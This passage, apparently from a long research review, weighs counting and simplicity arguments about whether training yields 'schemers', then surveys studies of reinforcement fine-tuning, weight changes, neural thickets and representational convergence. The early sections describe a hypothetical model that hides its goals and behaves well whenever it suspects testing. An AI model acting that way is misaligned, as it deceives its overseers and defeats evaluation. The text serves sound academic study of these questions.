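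Both points deserve some weight, but neither is close to decisive. Language models routinely respond to small cues, such as a "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. A model that writes a chain of thought can also reason for many steps in its text, even if its network is shallow.

### Functions, programs and weights

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read a draft of the post, put the objection differently in a March 2024 memo. He argued that the strict argument is wrong to count functions, because some functions fill far more of weight space than others. A sound argument, he said, would have to estimate what share of weight space leads to scheming. He cited evidence that a function's share of weight space is a good guide to whether SGD finds it, which fits Mingard and colleagues' results with small classifiers.

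Turner's diagnosis is more useful than a general attack on indifference because he identified what a better count would need. He had written two papers about how commonly AI systems would seek power, and he described himself as an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He limited his conclusion to models that have had pretraining and light reinforcement training, and did not claim that it covers systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, which include many later models.

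Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said he had never meant to count them. He gave the example of a few data points that lie on a straight line. A huge number of different programs draw that line, so it is wrong to count it as one solution against the vast number of ways to memorise the points.

To illustrate his point, suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. A program that draws the line needs 50 particular bits and ignores the other 950, so there are 2^950 such programs. A program that memorises the points needs 250 particular bits to store them, and its other 750 bits determine its answers everywhere else, so there are 2^750 of these. The memorising programs can compute far more functions, but the programs that draw the line outnumber them by 2^200, or about 10^60, to one. An argument that counts programs therefore predicts generalisation, and the parallel with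 overfitting doesn't refute it.

Steve Byrnes applied the same reasoning to goals in the comments under the post. The specification "The goal is helpfulness" is longer than one that says only "The goal is" and leaves the rest to chance. Whatever random bits follow will then serve as the goal, and a schemer can have any goal. On this account, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same.

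The comparison needs one more quantity, the cost of scheming itself. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify a goal that the developers would accept, and s the number of extra bits needed to make a model behave well for the sake of whatever other goal it has. Then

schemers / non-schemers = 2^(g − s)

If g is 300 and s is 100, there are 2^200 schemers for every non-schemer. If s is 400 instead, there are 2^100 non-schemers for every schemer. The huge number of possible goals doesn't determine which case is real.

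Byrnes argued that s is small for the systems people worry about. Deception is complicated, but discussions of powerful AI already assume a model that can plan and deceive, so training has to produce most of that complexity whether or not the model actually deceives. This seems right about the ability, though connecting it to a hidden goal may take more bits.

A similar saving could apply to g. A model that has learned from human text already represents a lot about what people want, so it may need only a pointer to that knowledge, as a Luther does. Hubinger thought even a pointer would be hard to get right, and compared it to a duckling's rule of following the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but sometimes a person. His answer depends on how easily training on human text picks out the right pointer, and nobody has measured that.

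Critics also questioned whether Hubinger had been counting weights in his talk, because reordering a network's neurons already gives an enormous number of copies, so there could not be only one "Christ" model. Hubinger answered that the talk was simplified and that he tries to use the most realistic measure he can analyse. Turner found this unconvincing because, by his account, Hubinger agrees that nobody understands weight space well enough to count in it. Turner also considered a measure on abstract programs even less relevant to neural networks than a count of functions.

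Hubinger's version is logically sound, but no measurements from a real network support it. Researchers have so far measured volumes only for small classifiers and for the regions around single trained models, and no one has separated schemers from other networks to compare their volumes. His formula for programs also assumes something like the separate goal that Belrose and Pope doubt exists.

### Carlsmith's reply and the missing test

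Carlsmith accepted that hazy reasoning would once have led people to take overfitting seriously, but he didn't think that was a mistake. If Bob went out last week in a town with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, it would be reasonable to guess that he went to the cinema, even if we then learned that he chose golf. We would learn little from this about whether he likes Chinese food. To change our minds about that, we would need evidence about his tastes in restaurants.

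Similarly, Carlsmith argued that the success of neural networks is evidence against scheming only if it shows that training has a bias against schemers too. The obvious candidate is a bias towards simplicity, but some people think simplicity favours schemers. Another might be a bias towards models that behave the same way during and after training, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Carlsmith thought the extra reasoning that scheming requires mattered more than the simplicity of a schemer's goals.

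His reply refutes the claim that counting arguments provide no evidence, but it is weaker as a case for a large probability. A town's 1,000 Chinese restaurants are evidence about Bob because restaurants need customers to survive, so their number reflects how often people eat there. The number of goals we can list has no such connection to how many training runs end in each one. We may still be right to stay uncertain, but the long list of goals adds little to that uncertainty.

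Another commenter argued that the parallel with overfitting relies on hindsight. Early attempts to train networks probably went wrong in many ways, and researchers now avoid overfitting because they spent years finding methods that work. No one has done the same to prevent scheming, and Yudkowsky has argued that there may be only one chance to succeed.

In its simplest form, this reply conflicts with the experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, whose networks generalised well without the usual safeguards against memorising. The reply is stronger when applied to the design of the networks. If researchers kept today's components partly because they worked, as Teney and colleagues think, the good generalisation that Belrose and Pope cite is partly the result of people's search for designs that worked.

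Researchers could reliably guide that search by testing networks on examples kept back from training. A network that overfits does badly on those examples, so they could discard the designs that failed. A capable schemer would do well on the same kind of test, because it would behave well whenever it thought it was being tested. This difference makes past success with overfitting less reassuring, but it doesn't make schemers any more likely to appear.

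### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

The argument remained popular after 2024. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that an AI might not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's post objected that the argument would also rule out image classifiers and chatbots. Chatbots even follow instructions in languages that were missing from their instruction training, although countless other ways of performing well in that training would have made them fail to do so.

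The commenter on the other side answered that a count has to weight each outcome by its probability, and that under every reasonable measure most of the likely outcomes are still not what developers want. Weighting is the right correction, but it makes the conclusion depend on the weights instead of the number of outcomes. If one lottery ticket has a 90 percent chance of winning, it doesn't help to know that there are a million others. The claim about every reasonable measure needs its own evidence, and the commenter didn't give any measure under which the result could be checked.

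In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to a creationist one. Creationists calculate that a working protein is far too unlikely to arise by chance, but they assume it must assemble in a single step. Evolution keeps what works and modifies it. The proteins that detect red and green light in the eye are about 96 percent alike, so evolution can easily get from one to the other, however many useless proteins are possible. Gyges argues that AI developers similarly move from existing models and human data to slightly different models, and that only the systems within reach matter.

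This refutes arguments that rely only on the size of the space, but the comparison with evolution also creates a problem for optimists. Evolution selects proteins that help organisms reproduce, and their other properties are by-products. Training likewise selects for what the loss or reward measures, and the dispute is about motives that may affect neither. Gyges concedes that careless developers could still cause a disaster and rejects only the claim that this is almost certain. On this view, human data makes human values easier to learn but doesn't guarantee which ones a model acquires.

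A LessWrong post of May 2026 made a related argument using Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the length of a random line across a circle. As with the puzzle about the size of a random square, the answer depends on the method of random choice. The post's author thought that describing complex models by their goals alone could distort proportions, the way a flat map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

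One reader replied that some of the possible weights of an enormous transformer would give a superintelligent system, but hardly any of those systems would be friendly. The author answered that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would probably give a blob of brain tissue without legs, yet natural selection reliably produces clever animals with legs. It is unclear how hard it would be to make training produce friendliness as reliably.

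The same reader made up some figures to illustrate the disagreement. They put the chance of friendliness at less than one in 10 to the power of 9,999 for a random network, around 20 percent after pretraining, and perhaps 50 percent after further training. The reader stressed that these were the first numbers that came to mind, and that the final odds depend almost entirely on how training changes the starting odds. We can therefore infer very little about a trained network from the odds for a random one.

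A narrower argument than either of Carlsmith's is still viable. Anyone making it has to name an inductive bias, give evidence that the training process has it, and show that it favours an unwanted goal over the intended one among models that earn the same reward. The coin experiment meets that standard for the goal of going right, since a plausible bias towards simple rules explains both the failure and its repair. Hubinger's argument from simplicity has the right form for scheming, but it depends on values of g and s that no one has measured, and on whether the bias towards simplicity outweighs the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning.

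## 2022 to 2026: What reinforcement training changes in a pretrained model

Reinforcement training starts from a pretrained network that is already fluent, so the low odds of finding such a network by chance no longer matter. The main questions are how far training moves the model and what determines the direction. The usual objective rewards good answers and penalizes changes in the model's behaviour. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, but experiments suggest that models tend to stay fairly close to their starting point even without it.

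### The reward and the penalty

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with an objective that subtracts a penalty from the reward. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, write it in a form that also covers many later methods:

J(π) = average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and R is the answer's reward. π is the model in training, treated as a list of probabilities for all possible answers. π_ref is a frozen copy, normally of the model before reinforcement training. The KL divergence is zero when π and π_ref give the same probabilities, and each nat of divergence lowers the objective by β. At β = 0.25, a change that adds one nat improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.25.

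If the model could give any probability to any answer, a little algebra would show where training leads. The objective equals

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. In other words, the best result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales.

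Suppose a model gives one of three kinds of answer to a prompt, and β is 0.25:

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.20 | 1 | e^4 ≈ 54.6 | 0.93 |
| Rude | 0.79 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

Rude answers were 79 times as likely as gibberish before reinforcement training, and they still are, because both earn the same reward. This limits what follows from premise 5, that rewards depend on outputs and not on what produces them. If a human-like answer and an alien one earn the same reward, the objective preserves their relative odds from pretraining rather than favoring the kind of network that fills more of weight space. This protects human-like answers only to the extent that pretraining made them more likely, and the protection doesn't extend to how the model computes them.

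The model might also produce a strange answer, such as a string of symbols, that the model imitating human ratings scores too highly. Suppose this answer starts with a probability of 10^-12 and gets a mistaken reward of 5. At β = 0.25 its multiplier is e^20, about 485 million, which still leaves it with a probability of only 1 in 24,000. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is e^50, about 5 × 10^21. The strange answer then has nearly all the probability, and the helpful one falls below one in a million. The two are equally likely at a β of about 0.15, so a modest change in β can determine which answer the model usually gives.

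The formula gives the end point of training, but a training program can reach it only by trying out answers. If it sampled a billion answers to this prompt, it would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the strange one. But all answers depend on the same weights, so rewarding mildly odd answers can make odder ones more likely, and training might approach the strange answer in steps.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

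Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, learn largely from maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Developers differ over whether to keep the KL penalty for this kind of training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, list ten openly released models, seven of which were trained with the penalty. These seven include DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained directly from a pretrained model. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a model for maths and code, was trained without it. Recipes such as DAPO also omit the penalty, which makes β zero in Zhu and colleagues' formula. Following DAPO, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) left it out when they compared six training methods in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, so that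 it would not hold back learning. Developers of closed models may do something else.

DAPO has no KL term to limit the total change in the model, but it still uses clipping to limit the speed of change. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction in a given round, training stops pushing it up for that round. If the fraction is 20 percent, a hundred rounds could still raise a very rare token's probability by a factor of 1.2^100, or about 83 million.

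Including a KL term in training may have little effect. Yue and colleagues also tested a coefficient of 0.001. If that number is the β of the formula and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by e^1,000, about 10^434. We therefore can't infer anything from the presence of a KL term without knowing β and the scale of the rewards. The penalty may also be less necessary when answers are checked automatically, because an automatic checker is less likely to give a huge reward to a wrong answer to a sum than a model of human ratings is to give one to a contrived string of symbols.

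### Why models stay close anyway

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) left out the KL term and measured how far models moved. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on maths, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared reinforcement training, which gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers that someone else supplies. They ran dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare models that were equally good at the new task.

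The models that had gone through reinforcement training kept nearly all of their earlier abilities. The others scored worse on unrelated tests as they improved at the new task, and their scores fell most steeply when the task was maths. The amount of forgetting depended mainly on the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, regardless of the training method. In a small experiment with images, this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, where the measurements were noisier, the divergence accounted for 71 percent.

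The image experiment also shows why the two methods differ. A network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. Suppose the picture is a 4, and the network starts with a probability of 0.5 for "4", 0.1 for "8" and 0.4 for the odd digits. In the idealised case that Shenfeld and colleagues analyse, reinforcement training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in proportion, which gives 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "8". The divergence from the original is ln(1/0.6), about 0.5 nats. Supervised fine-tuning with every even picture labelled "8" would be equally correct, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), about 2.3 nats.

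Reinforcement training stays closer to the original model because it learns from answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing four methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the original, whether or not they also discouraged wrong answers. The two that used answers from elsewhere moved further. In the image task, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement training when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original network's outputs. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the network ended up from the original, whichever method was used to train it.

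The earlier formula gives the same result. If the rewards are 0 and 1 and β shrinks towards zero, π* becomes the original distribution with the wrong answers removed. Real training departs from this ideal, partly because it reinforces frequent answers more often, so a common correct answer can crowd out a rare one.

Unlike the counting arguments, this result rests on a measured inductive bias. However, the training favours solutions that resemble the pretrained model, so the bias supports the optimists' case only if pretraining has already produced something human-like. The result also concerns average behaviour, which can hide rare events. If training made some strange answer a thousand times as common, from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence would be only about 0.006 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know how the largest models behave.

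### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement training mostly reweights answers a model already gives, the original model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose the original model solves each of a test's two problems in 2 percent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98^128, about 92 percent. If training raises the success rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but pass@128 can't exceed 50 percent.

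Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion weights with reinforcement-trained versions of the same models on maths, programming and questions about images. The reinforcement-trained versions did better with a single attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

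With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model solved 25 in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was soundly reasoned. The trained model also solved 25 such problems, 23 of them with sound reasoning. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, gave similar results.

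Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions. On the two competition problems they examined, these solutions resembled those the original was most likely to write. The sample is very small, but it suggests that this training had not given the model a reasoning style of its own, a risk that may grow with longer training.

The KL formula doesn't predict the loss of coverage. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, its optimum raises the success rate on every problem that the original model can solve at all. The loss must come from how training works in practice, and a likely cause is the small number of attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem in these runs. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a batch of eight contains a success only about 3 percent of the time. Under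 GRPO, a common method that grades each answer against the others for the same prompt, eight failures provide no training signal for that problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the shared weights and can erase the rare solution. Sampling 32 answers per problem raises the chance of a success to about 12 percent. Yue and colleagues found that this change improved coverage slightly, although the original model still solved more problems at large k.

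The experiments included a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much stronger model R1. This model solved more problems at every k than the model it was trained from. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore give a small model new abilities, because the training examples come from a stronger model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the wider conclusion, claiming that reinforcement training can take a model beyond its original abilities if the problems follow a planned progression, or curriculum. Given the 3 percent figure, this is plausible, because practice on easier problems could raise the success rate on harder ones until the model is rewarded often enough to learn. Yue and colleagues left open whether reinforcement training on a much larger scale would produce a model that surpasses the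 original.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. As Yue and colleagues point out, even random typing would eventually produce every correct solution, so the claim that the original model could already solve a problem needs a limit on the number of attempts. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It will write the whole proof about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 percent per step, it will write the whole proof in 36 percent of attempts. Reinforcement training can therefore combine steps that were already common into results that, in practice, no one would have seen from the pretrained model. Those results could include a long plan that nobody wanted.

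### How many weights move

How much a model's weights change doesn't determine how much its behaviour changes. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of their ten models before and after reinforcement training. Between 68.5 and 96 percent were unchanged, meaning that they differed by no more than 0.00001, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86 percent of its 671 billion weights through more than 8,000 training steps, but the remaining 14 percent come to about 94 billion.

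The changes were spread over nearly all parts of the networks and were not confined to a few directions. Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained two models from the same starting point, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change. The retrained models scored slightly better than the first versions, and more than 90 percent of their weights ended up the same. Training seemed to change a small, fairly predictable set of weights.

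Many weights appear unchanged after reinforcement training because of rounding. These models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. The closest values to 0.02 that this format can store are about 0.00012 away, so a much smaller change to a weight of 0.02 is lost when the software rounds the number. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the model performed just as well, and no weights stayed unchanged.

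Zhu and colleagues also found a flaw in the original count. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can change by less than the fixed threshold and be counted as unchanged. With a stricter test on newer models, they found that reinforcement training left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The lowest shares of unchanged weights under reinforcement training came from a small model trained for unusually long, over 3,000 steps. In their own run, more weights also changed as training went on.

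They don't think rounding explains everything. The training software they examined keeps its running totals in 32 bits, so small changes can add up over many steps. The changes also occur in similar places each time. The researchers compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model with different data and methods. For a typical pair, 55 to 60 percent of the weights changed in either model had changed in both, compared with the 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. This extra overlap disappeared when they rearranged the starting weights without changing the network's function. The layout of the pretrained weights therefore seems to influence where later changes occur.

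*Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that reinforcement training changes relatively few weights in bfloat16, but its comparison of different models shows no shared direction of change. Both findings can hold because training runs can change the same weights in different directions. Pretraining may therefore determine which weights change without determining how they change.

None of these percentages measures how much a model's character or reasoning has changed. Changing a few weights can have a larger effect than changing many, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight changes were poor predictors of forgetting.

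### Random steps from a pretrained model

If small changes are enough, useful settings of the weights may be common around a pretrained model. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to every weight of the Qwen2.5 models and measuring their performance on several tasks. Around the smallest model, with half a billion weights, none of 500 altered versions did as well as the original on GSM8K. Around the 32-billion-weight model, 64 percent did as well or better. On Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, the share rose from 8 to 60 percent. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood where useful settings are common a thicket.

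Even if the noise had no real effect, chance differences in scoring would put about half of the altered models level with the original or above it. The rise from 0 to 64 percent therefore partly shows that large models tolerate noise. Tolerance isn't the whole explanation, because the share of altered models that improved by a clear margin, such as 5 percent, also rose with model size.

Most of the improved versions did better only on particular tasks, and noise that helped with one task often hurt another. Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It tries up to 5,000 random changes, scores each on 200 practice problems, keeps the best 50 versions, and answers each new question by a vote among them. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement methods on models of up to 8 billion weights. But in the main comparison, the models trained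 with those methods gave only one answer per question, and they also improved when voting was used. On GSM8K, about three in five of the answers RandOpt corrected had been wrong only in their format.

Random changes to networks without pretraining achieved almost nothing at any size. The chance of finding a useful network depends on where the search begins, as the estimate for Pythia-31M also suggests. A small experiment with curves suggests that the cause is the variety of the training data. Random changes to a network that had learned to continue many kinds of curve produced many different continuations, while changes to a network that had only seen straight lines did not.

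Thickets also support a local version of premise 4. If many neighbours of a pretrained model do equally well on a task but differ elsewhere, a reward for that task can't determine which one training selects. Gan and Isola suggest there may be thickets of personalities as well as skills. How much this matters depends on whether the neighbours work differently or just word their outputs differently.

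Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that RandOpt's gains can be had without changing the network's weights. They first reproduced the gains, then changed less and less of the model. Adding noise to a single layer produced much of the gain on Countdown. Finally, they left every weight alone and added a fixed random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary. Each set of random numbers makes the model favor some tokens over others at every step. A token whose number is 0.5, for example, has its odds against a token whose number is zero multiplied by e^0.5, about 1.65. As in RandOpt, they scored the versions on practice problems, kept the best 50, and took a vote among their answers.

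These were the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Method | Versions tried | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | – | 63.3% |
| Original model, vote over ordinary random samples | – | 77.7% |
| Random changes to all weights, vote | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Random changes to all weights, vote | 5,000 | 80.7% |
| Random token preferences, frozen weights, vote | 1,000 | 81.3% |

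Voting helps because correct attempts tend to reach the same answer, while wrong ones vary. If 51 independent attempts are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 90 percent of the time. Real attempts share some mistakes, so the benefit is smaller. Ordinary sampling with a vote still accounts for most of the gain in the table. Choosing the best versions matters more for weak models, whose unfiltered answers are often wrong.

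The frozen model does best on MATH-500. When Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 tries under the original test conditions, they couldn't distinguish the results in 22 of 28 comparisons. The frozen model did better in three of the others and worse in three. Their analysis of the weight changes also suggests that the neighbours are less unusual than the word "expert" implies. When noise in the weights changed the model's top choice of token, a simple calculation that treated the noise as a direct shift in token scores predicted the same change about 90 percent of the time.

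This makes RandOpt's gains weaker evidence for thickets of experts, although Dufour and colleagues accept that pretrained models may have useful structure around them. Their language experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, and Gan and Isola found the densest thicket around a model more than four times that size.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked for thickets in 18 language models and used a stricter test. They made 300 random changes to each model, kept the 20 versions that scored best on one set of GSM8K problems, and tried those 20 on new problems. In 12 of the models, at least one version still beat the original. On average, though, only about a fifth of the 20 did, so most had been selected because of luck or quirks of the first set. The researchers also searched for versions that had picked up a particular behaviour,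 such as answering in a certain language. They succeeded more often when the behaviour survived larger deviations from the ideal adjustment, because a random change was then more likely to be close enough. They never found the three behaviours that tolerated the least deviation.

The same team offers a broader explanation for why small changes have such large effects. They froze each model and trained a single list of numbers per layer, which they added to the model's internal signals identically for every input. This raised average accuracy across 17 tasks from 62.0 to 74.6 percent. LoRA, a standard method of supervised fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, reached 74.5 percent with about 200 times as many adjustable numbers. Because the added numbers are the same for every question, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. Gröger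 and colleagues conclude that the models already had the ability and training only had to bring it out.

That conclusion needs some care, because the same method could also teach models an arbitrary table of word pairs that no pretraining text contained. A constant push can evidently store new information as well as bring out old skills. Applying the method to OLMo-2-7B at 15 points in its training gives stronger evidence. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the push raised accuracy on simple text classification from 57 to 86 percent. On science and expert questions, neither the push nor LoRA did better than always giving the most common answer until the model had seen about 105 billion tokens. For the tasks in this experiment, later training could draw out an ability only after pretraining had built it, but these were supervised methods and short-answer tests, so long reinforcement training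 may achieve more.

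## 2024 to 2026: Whether trained networks compute as people do

If reinforcement training mostly draws on what a pretrained model can already do, any human-like computation in the finished model probably comes from pretraining. Fluent text is poor evidence that a model computes as people do, so researchers have compared which inputs different networks treat as similar and traced the internal steps by which individual networks reach their answers.

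### Which things a network treats as alike

Inside a network, each input becomes a list of numbers called its representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that representations are becoming more alike across networks, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The same world produces both the pictures and the text, and the researchers think all these networks are approaching the same statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

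The lists can't be compared number by number, because they differ in length and have no common order. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For a picture of a heron, a program finds the ten other pictures whose representations are closest to the heron's, and the ten other captions whose representations are closest to that of the heron's caption. If two of those captions belong to two of those pictures, the heron scores 0.2. The models' score is the average over all the pictures, so it is 1 if every neighbour matches.

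The best pair of models scored 0.16, meaning they shared 1.6 neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still unexplained.

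One of their explanations bears on premise 4, that many different networks would do equally well in training. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so as training covers more tasks, the set of networks that do equally well should shrink. They also expect larger networks to come closer to the best solution, and simplicity bias to rule out needlessly complicated ones. This is a counting argument in reverse and has a similar weakness. If the number of solutions falls from 10 to the power of 1,000 to 10 to the power of 500, the remaining ones may still differ widely, and none has to resemble a brain.

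Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a single end point. They consider networks that learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best such network gives two observations a and b a similarity, up to a constant, of

ln [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If two events each make up 10 percent of observations, they would coincide 1 percent of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 2 percent of the time, their similarity is ln 2, or about 0.69. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the pictures would occur together exactly as often as the descriptions, so a network would learn the same similarities from either.

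Real pictures and text don't contain exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a description can't convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to draw. They expect two models to agree only to the extent that their data share information. They also suggest that models may converge because researchers often try to build systems that imitate people and may have neglected other kinds of intelligence.

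### What is left after better measurement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), who also looked for thickets in 18 language models, checked the evidence for convergence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that several measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is that wider networks have more numbers in each representation, so more chance correlations add to the score. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

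Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffled versions of the data, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling usually produced. After this correction, measures that compare the arrangement of all the inputs at once lost most of their upward trend. Each input's nearest neighbours still overlapped across networks, but the distances to those neighbours did not match.

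Even this agreement may be fairly coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may simply be another vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, let one vision model and one language model choose neighbours from much larger sets:

| Pictures to choose from | Neighbours compared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 |
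| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 |

In the larger set, the vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make. Both choices are sensible, but they don't overlap. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 percent of the set, whatever its size, the score held steady. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

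Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million pictures is harder than finding them among a thousand, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this change of scale causes at least part of the fall in the score. But Koepke and colleagues found that two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept agreeing as the set grew, so the harder test can't explain the whole fall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity changed the scale and the type of measure at the same time. This makes it harder to say why the neighbours in Gröger and colleagues' study matched when the overall arrangement didn't.

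Researchers also disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent models under the original conditions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both teams agree that a vision model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

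A high score would still be weak evidence of how a network computes, because the measure compares the results of the computation and not the process that produced them. Similarly, two librarians' shelves could look much the same even if one read every book before shelving it and the other copied the subject from the publisher's label.

### Comparing models with people

The comparisons so far are between machines. Huh and colleagues' most direct comparison with people concerns colour. They repeated an earlier experiment in which language models trained only on text placed colour words at distances that closely matched how different the colours look to people. Counting which colours appear together in photographs gave roughly the same arrangement. A model can evidently recover part of the structure of human perception from text alone, although most of that text was written by people who can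 see.

Studies that compare models with brains typically record people's brain activity while they read or listen, then test how well a model's representations of the same words predict that activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses this approach to test the Platonic hypothesis. If brains also reflect the shared model of reality, anything that brings AI models closer to it should also make them more brain-like.

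These studies need careful controls. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of measure can change which model counts as most brain-like, and that a prediction method with many adjustable parameters can score well even if the model is not similar to a brain. Untrained convolutional networks already resembled brain activity in the Johns Hopkins experiment, so a comparison also has to subtract the similarity due to architecture alone before attributing the rest to training.

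A real correlation could also have several causes. A brain and a language model might both respond to how unusual a word is, or to the topic of a sentence, and this could account for much of the score even if they work out what the sentence means in different ways.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Testing whether two networks can behave identically but compute differently requires a pair that agrees on every input. Researchers can't check this in language models, which have too many possible inputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, studies a case small enough to check, the two skull-drawing networks mentioned at the start.

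Each network receives the position of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that completely records its behaviour at that resolution. Plotting any one neuron's output at every pixel produces another picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose the ones they liked from a set of 15, and the software made altered copies of the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Anyone could continue from someone else's published picture. Nobody set out to make a skull. Left-right symmetry appeared early in the picture's ancestry, then something like a face, and later the skull.

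Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used SGD to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy the skull. Each of the 100,000 training steps used all 65,536 pixels. The second network's neurons look different from the first's, even though the two networks produce pictures that look the same.

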